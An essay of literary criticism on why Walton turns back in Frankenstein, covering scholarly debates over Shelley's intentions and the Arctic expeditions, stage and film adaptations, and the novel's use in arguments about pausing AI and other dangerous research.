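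These arguments give readers strong reason to distrust the morals that Victor states, since "Learn from me" and "avoid ambition" both come from a man who wants something from his listener and contradicts himself within days. They give much less reason to doubt the events on the ship. Walton is the only witness to the sailors' demand, but it humiliated him, and he had no reason to invent it. A reader can decide that Walton was right to turn back without trusting anybody's opinion about ambition.

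The sailors do not narrate any part of the novel. Walton reports Victor's speech to them at length and in Victor's words, but only summarises their demand. Readers therefore get the sailors' case for going home from Walton, who did not want to turn back, yet it is still much more convincing than Victor's speech.

### Did Shelley intend a warning?

Stableford (1995), in *Frankenstein and the Origins of Science Fiction*, doubts that Mary Shelley planned the book as a warning to scientists. Her subtitle calls Victor a modern Prometheus, after the Greek mythical figure who stole fire from the gods, and Percy Shelley regarded Prometheus as a hero. Stableford also relies on Mary Shelley's later account of how the book began, with a nightmare in which a creator confronts what he has made. She had promised to write a horror story, so that scene had to be horrible, and she built the rest of the plot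 around it. On this account, Victor is ruined because the story was meant to be horror, and his ruin is poor evidence of what she thought about science.

This is a good argument about Victor but a weak one about Walton. Shelley's nightmare did not require an explorer. She added Walton when she expanded the tale, and she could have let him reach the pole or drown on the way. She had him turn back, so his return reveals more about her intentions than Victor's ruin does, although it does not show whether she meant readers to admire it.

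Stableford also warns against assuming that Shelley thought Walton a fool. Modern readers know that Walton's voyage was hopeless, but this was not certain in 1818. This point is fair, though the whaler William Scoresby had already argued in public that the polar sea was frozen.

### The dispute over the Admiralty expeditions

In the late 1990s some critics began to argue that Shelley was targeting British Arctic exploration. Francis Spufford, a journalist and popular historian, claimed in *I May Be Some Time* (1997) that she wanted "to chill the fancy" of a public excited by Barrow's talk of northern discovery. He saw both Victor and Walton as daring, very male experimenters, and treated Walton as a stand-in for Barrow. Jessica Richard argued in 2003 that Shelley deliberately set Victor's story against the expeditions "that were about to set sail". In 2011 Adriana Craciun called Walton's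 story "a timely warning against Britain's Arctic fever". If these critics are right, Walton's restraint has a political purpose, because he does what Shelley wanted the Admiralty to do.

Cavell's main answer is that the dates do not work. The order of events, mostly as she reconstructs it, was as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October–November 1816 | Shelley drafts Walton's letters and reads "old voyages" |
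| February 1817 | The *Quarterly*'s October 1816 issue comes out, with an article by Barrow on the Northwest Passage |
| Spring 1817 | Shelley finishes the manuscript |
| 20 November 1817 | The Royal Society proposes voyages to the Northwest Passage and around Greenland |
| 10 December 1817 | The head of the Admiralty announces two expeditions, one of them to the pole |
| 1 January 1818 | *Frankenstein* comes out, and a newspaper reports the polar plan on the same day |
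| February 1818 | The *Quarterly*'s October 1817 issue comes out, with Barrow's account of the plans |
| Late April 1818 | The ships sail |

Richard relied on the issue of the *Quarterly* dated October 1817, and suggested that Shelley had changed Walton's letters in proof after reading it. But the magazine often appeared months late, and this issue came out after the novel. Barrow probably did not begin the article until November. In 1816, when Shelley began the book, Barrow was working on an expedition up the Congo. John Franklin, later a famous Arctic explorer, applied to join it because he saw no other likely way to win promotion.

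Craciun relied on the earlier issue of the *Quarterly*, which came out while Shelley was still writing. In that issue Barrow called for a new search for the Northwest Passage, but he didn't mention reviving the theory of an open polar sea or indicate that anyone was planning an expedition. There is also no record that Shelley read his article. Her journal mentions an unspecified issue of the *Quarterly* on 29 and 30 May 1817, which Richard takes to be this one. Cavell thinks it was more likely the issue published on 20 May, which contained nothing about the Arctic.

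Cavell is clearly right that Shelley did not write Walton's story in response to the 1818 expeditions, since nobody had planned them when she finished the manuscript. Craciun also makes a weaker claim, that Barrow's article strengthened a disapproval Shelley already felt. The dates allow this, but there is no good evidence for it.

Cavell is not entirely consistent about evidence. She treats the lack of a journal entry for Barrow's article as evidence that Shelley didn't read it, but she thinks Shelley probably read the reports of Scoresby's lecture, which have no journal entry either. The cases differ because the Creature's sledge journey resembles Scoresby's plan, while Walton's letters can be explained without Barrow's article.

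The dates also cannot show what Shelley thought of polar voyages in general, since she could have thought Walton reckless without knowing about Barrow's plans. Cavell herself argues that Shelley read books explaining why a ship could not reach the pole, and then sent Walton there in a ship. Cavell adds that Shelley might well have thought Barrow "dangerously rash" if she had known what he was going to propose.

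Cavell rejects the view that Shelley was targeting the Admiralty, but she largely agrees that Walton's return teaches restraint. She thinks Shelley chose the Arctic for artistic reasons and doubts that Shelley meant an unequivocal rebuke to exploration. Still, she concludes that the novel "endorses an ambitious British explorer's decision to turn back in defeat". She disagrees with Spufford, Richard and Craciun mostly about whom Shelley had in mind, not about whether Walton was right to turn back.

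Cavell also allows that the 1831 text might support these critics. By then the Admiralty had been sending ships and men north for years, with results that ranged from fairly successful to disastrous. Shelley could have expressed disapproval when she revised the novel, and Walton's new remorse about endangering his crew would fit that reading. But Cavell considers the evidence ambiguous at best, and one of Shelley's few remarks about these expeditions is friendly. When a man gave up looking for her house, she teased him that "Captain Parry was not so easily deterred" from seeking the North Pole. William Edward Parry tried to reach it over the ice in 1827 and stopped about 500 miles short.

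## Walton and Frankenstein in arguments for stopping dangerous work

### Why many people know the story without Walton

Many people who know *Frankenstein* from the stage or screen have never come across Walton. The first play based on the novel, Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption! or, The Fate of Frankenstein* (1823), left out the scenes on the ship and made the Creature mute, and many later adaptations did the same, according to Literary Hub's *200 Years of Frankenstein On Stage and Onscreen*. Mary Shelley saw the play and was "most amused", although she thought the story "not well managed". Its success led her father, William Godwin, to publish a second edition of the novel that year, according to Romantic Circles' *Plays of Frankenstein*.

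James Whale's 1931 film, with Boris Karloff as the Creature, has no Walton either. SlashFilm's *Frankenstein's Most Accurate Adaptation Has A Huge Difference From The Sci-Fi Novel* points out that Whale was really adapting a stage play. Early in the film, Frankenstein's worried fiancée brings a friend and an old teacher to the laboratory on the night of the creation. Evans, in *The Problem with Frankenstein Films*, prefers this quick start because it gets straight to the point of the story. That is fair if the point is what Victor makes, but without the ship there is no crew, and nobody gives up a dangerous project because other people ask him to.

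Kenneth Branagh brought Walton back in *Mary Shelley's Frankenstein* (1994) and made him much harsher. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript of the film, one of his men warns him of mutiny and asks how many more lives the voyage will cost. "As many as it takes!" he answers. He later tells Victor that he will be "hailed as the benefactor of our species", almost what Victor tells the sailors in the novel. Walton turns back only after Victor has died and the Creature has chosen to burn with the body. The ice breaks up, someone asks where to go, and he says "Home" without giving a reason. In a 2004 Hallmark miniseries, Donald Sutherland's Walton agrees to go home after hearing Victor's story. Unlike Walton's letters in the novel, both versions make Victor's story look like the reason he turns back.

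### How del Toro's captain comes to turn home

Guillermo del Toro's 2025 film for Netflix replaces Walton with Captain Anderson, whose Danish ship is stuck in the ice in 1857. An officer tells him that the men are hungry and exhausted and need "assurances" that they will head back to St Petersburg once they have freed the ship, according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Frankenstein (2025)*. The sailors in the novel make a very similar demand, but del Toro puts his version at the start, before Anderson has met Victor. Anderson refuses, shouting that it is not the men's place to think anything and that they will reach the North Pole.

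By the end of del Toro's film, Captain Anderson has heard both Victor and the Creature, and has seen the Creature forgive the dying Victor. He orders his men to put down their weapons and lets the Creature go, although the Creature killed six of the crew on the night Victor came aboard. The Creature then frees the ship. When an officer asks for orders, Anderson says, "Turn around." Netflix Tudum's *'Frankenstein' Ending Explained* (2025) explains that he is thinking back on Victor's story. Victor tells Anderson, "You share my sickness," and del Toro calls the captain "a surrogate for Victor".

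Anderson's reasons are therefore different from Walton's. Anderson's ship is free and he could sail on, whereas Walton promised to turn back while his ship was still trapped in ice, and never faced an open route to the pole. Nobody is pressing Anderson when he gives the order, and he doesn't complain about it afterwards. Del Toro has more or less filmed the restraint reading, but he had to move the sailors' demand and change the captain's answer to do it.

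Netflix Tudum describes Shelley's Walton as much like Anderson, with "no regard for the safety of those around him". The description fits Anderson at the start of the film and Branagh's Walton, but it is unfair to the Walton of the novel. Although he endangered his crew, he told them he would not take them further north against their strong wishes.

In a clip included in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, a radio discussion from October 2025, del Toro says he wanted Victor's arrogance in his film to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". He doesn't mention the captain, the character who turns back, in that clip.

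### Whether Victor went wrong before or after making the Creature

Most writers who use the novel to discuss technology argue about what Victor did wrong. In his 2012 essay "Love Your Monsters", the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argued mainly that Victor's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it out of hubris (quoted in The New Atlantis, a magazine on technology and ethics). Latour (2015) explained that he had compared Victor's flight with the way people on both left and right react to ecological problems. He wanted people to look after their technologies as they would their children.

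Latour's moral is not an argument for stopping. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, a summary from his publisher, applies it to technologies such as genetically modified organisms, which critics often call Frankenfoods. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* suggests that OpenAI, which Elon Musk co-founded with the aim of developing safer AI, was closer to what Latour had in mind. OpenAI has since become one of the leading AI developers, so a company can apparently fit Latour's idea of a caring parent while building as fast as its competitors.

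In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton answers Latour by rewriting the plot. He makes Victor an anxious assistant who runs away, while Victor's chemistry teacher, Waldman, creates the Creature, stays, and glories in what he has done. This is a neat objection to Latour, who wants the maker to be a patient parent. Waldman stays out of pride, and staying is only useful if the maker can see what is wrong with his creation.

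The New Atlantis agrees that Victor should have cared for the Creature but argues that Latour plays down Victor's ambition. On its account, Victor wronged the Creature even before abandoning him, by building a person for his own glory. The ambition also made Victor a bad parent, because he was thinking about a new species and the gratitude it would owe him, and could not see that he was making someone whose happiness would depend on him. If this is right, Victor could not have kept his ambition and simply added care.

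This argument is weakest where it attributes Victor's flight to his ambition. He runs because he finds the Creature hideous, and the magazine can only suggest that the real body may have shocked him after such grand dreams. But its moral claim doesn't depend on that step, since making a person for one's own glory could be wrong even if one then brought him up well.

The New Atlantis applies its reading to human cloning and to techniques that create a child from three people's genetic material. It argues that taking the future child's interests seriously may often mean that "we should simply forgo using these technologies". Unlike Latour's argument, this is an argument for stopping before creation. But it rests on the wrong done to the person created, so it would not apply to a weapon or to an AI system with no interests of its own.

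The magazine also blames Victor for working alone and heeding nobody else's judgment. It never mentions Walton, who would have been the obvious contrast, since he had a crew and in the end did what they asked.

Other writers think the key decision comes after creation. The Star's *Fight AI’s Frankenstein fate* reprints an essay that law professor Dov Greenbaum and biomedical informatics professor Mark Gerstein wrote for the *Los Angeles Times* in November 2025. They think Shelley's lesson is "don't walk away from what you create", and that people misread her as warning against creating dangerous things. In one of their examples, a court fined a California lawyer $10,000 because AI had invented 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief. They want governments to treat AI much like medicines, with standards for training, tests before release and monitoring afterwards.

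Greenbaum and Gerstein say the question is not whether to build advanced AI, because companies are already building it. But their own model includes a good deal of stopping. They point out that most new drugs fail in testing and never reach patients, and they would take a persistently faulty AI system off the market. A developer also has to decide whether to build each new system, even after building others.

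Victor faces this choice when the Creature asks for a companion. He already regrets making one being, and he destroys the second before she is alive because he fears that the pair could have children who would threaten humanity. In the WBUR discussion, the political scientist Eileen Hunt compares his reasoning with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry about AI that multiplies beyond human control. But she calls what he does a "tyrannical and murderous act of cruelty", however well he meant it. The New Atlantis allows that he may have been right to refuse, but argues that he did so for the wrong reason, out of concern for humanity and not for the Creature. This scene is much less comforting than Walton's voyage, but it is a closer parallel for a research laboratory.

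### Warnings that leave Walton out

In 2017 MIT Press published an edition of the novel annotated for scientists, engineers and "creators of all kinds". A review of it in Lawfare finds two cautionary tales in the book, one about hubris and one about refusing responsibility for what one has made. The reviewer associates hubris mainly with the 1831 text, and thinks that it ends with an unmistakable moral and that Victor repents. This is wrong about the ending, because Shelley hardly changed the last letters, and in 1831 Victor still finds nothing to blame in his conduct. The review also retells the Arctic scenes without Walton, so it includes Victor's illness and death but not the ship turning back.

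David Guston, one of the edition's editors, has elsewhere compared Victor with Rabbi Loew, who in Jewish legend made an artificial man, the golem, and could destroy it by erasing certain letters. Guston, quoted in The New Atlantis, thinks the rabbi was as bad a father as Victor but at least had a "kill switch". The New Atlantis accepts this as a sensible precaution for an engine, but not as an excuse for neglecting a person. A kill switch is also very different from Walton's decision to turn back, because it lets a maker carry on with dangerous work in the belief that he can stop it later.

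The economic historian Robert Skidelsky comes closer than most to discussing Walton. In *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, a lecture on whether people can prevent technology from destroying them, Skidelsky (2024) quotes Victor's dying advice to avoid ambition, even in science. He leaves out Victor's partial retraction and adds that science and discoveries "can never be innocent". He refers to Walton only as "the narrator" and does not mention that Walton went home.

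The missing sentence would have helped Skidelsky. He argues that people like Victor combine real benevolence with a hunger for power that takes them over, and Victor's dying hope that someone else may succeed is a strong example. Without it, the quotation makes Victor look wiser than he is. Skidelsky also writes that a battery brings the Creature to life. That detail is not in the novel, where Shelley never explains Victor's method, and laboratory equipment of this kind owes more to the films.

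Skidelsky's main modern example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb and then on computers for designing the hydrogen bomb. Skidelsky contrasts him with Albert Einstein, who wanted to stop further work on atomic weapons. Von Neumann thought it would be unethical for scientists not to pursue what they knew was feasible, according to a quotation Skidelsky takes from Benjamín Labatut's book *The MANIAC*. Here too, Skidelsky does not use Walton, who would have been a useful example of an ambitious man who did stop.

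Explicit appeals to Walton's return as a model for halting research in AI, biology or nuclear weapons are very hard to find. Nonzero's *Frankenstein as guiding light* comes from a project about averting global catastrophe, but its lesson is empathy with the Creature, and it doesn't mention Walton. Critics who read Walton as a warning to the Admiralty perhaps come closest, but they were writing about polar exploration. Part of the reason must be that many adaptations leave Walton out. Another is probably that he doesn't make anything, so his story doesn't help arguments about what makers owe their creations.

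### Would Walton's return work as a model for AI?

None of these writers compares Walton's decision with the choices facing AI developers. The comparison is easier to make now because in 2026 people working at AI companies began to argue publicly for slowing down. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones.

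No other ship in the novel is racing Walton to the pole, and the pole will be no more dangerous if he goes home. AI companies, however, are competing with one another. In the WBUR discussion, the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo describes a race between a handful of technology leaders. By his account, Elon Musk said that nobody should be doing this but joined in because the others would not stop. A company that left such a race might change only who finishes first. This would explain why the employees asked for an international effort as well as restraint by their own employers.

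When Walton turns back, his crew get the whole benefit, but a company that pauses alone may delay the danger very little. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" by its head, Dario Amodei. In a response that December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Rivals may be one reason the effect is so small, and another may be that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

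Rivalry also makes it harder to trust a competitor who calls for everyone to stop. When Musk called for a six-month pause in 2023, Skidelsky (2023) asked whether he and the other "contemporary Victor Frankensteins" were sincere or "merely jockeying for position". Walton's decision doesn't raise this doubt, because he gains nothing by going home and says so.

The danger to Walton's ship is also easy to see. Some harms from AI are visible, such as the invented court cases, but people disagree about how likely the worst ones are. Greenbaum and Gerstein note that even the designers cannot reliably predict what their systems will produce, and sometimes learn of a problem only well after the damage. Walton needed a delegation in his cabin to make him act on a danger he could see, so a developer may need much more persuading to act on one that is only predicted.

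The employees who signed the July letter are a little like Walton's sailors, because they do the work and could refuse to continue. But most of the people whom an AI disaster would hurt do not work for these companies and cannot take their objections directly to the people in charge. The employees may also lose their power. Walton gave way partly because he could not sail the ship alone, and a company that automates its research will need fewer people who could refuse to do the work.

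Turning back also ends the danger for Walton, once his ship is clear of the ice. He loses very little except his hopes, since the warm and beautiful land he expected at the pole does not exist. Stopping work on AI could mean a much greater loss if the technology would have cured diseases. Skidelsky quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks a permanent freeze on technology would probably be a catastrophe in itself. This objection applies much less to a delay, but a delay would also leave existing AI systems in use. Victor similarly stopped work on a companion for his creature while the creature was still free, and it killed his friend and his wife.

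The sailors' timing is the part of the episode that fits AI best. They asked Walton to promise to turn back while the ship was still trapped in ice, before he could be tempted to sail on. A company could likewise agree on what would make it stop before it has a powerful new model it badly wants to use. But the sailors would be on board when the ice opened and could hold Walton to his word. An AI company's promise would need someone with similar power to enforce it, and probably the same promise from its rivals.
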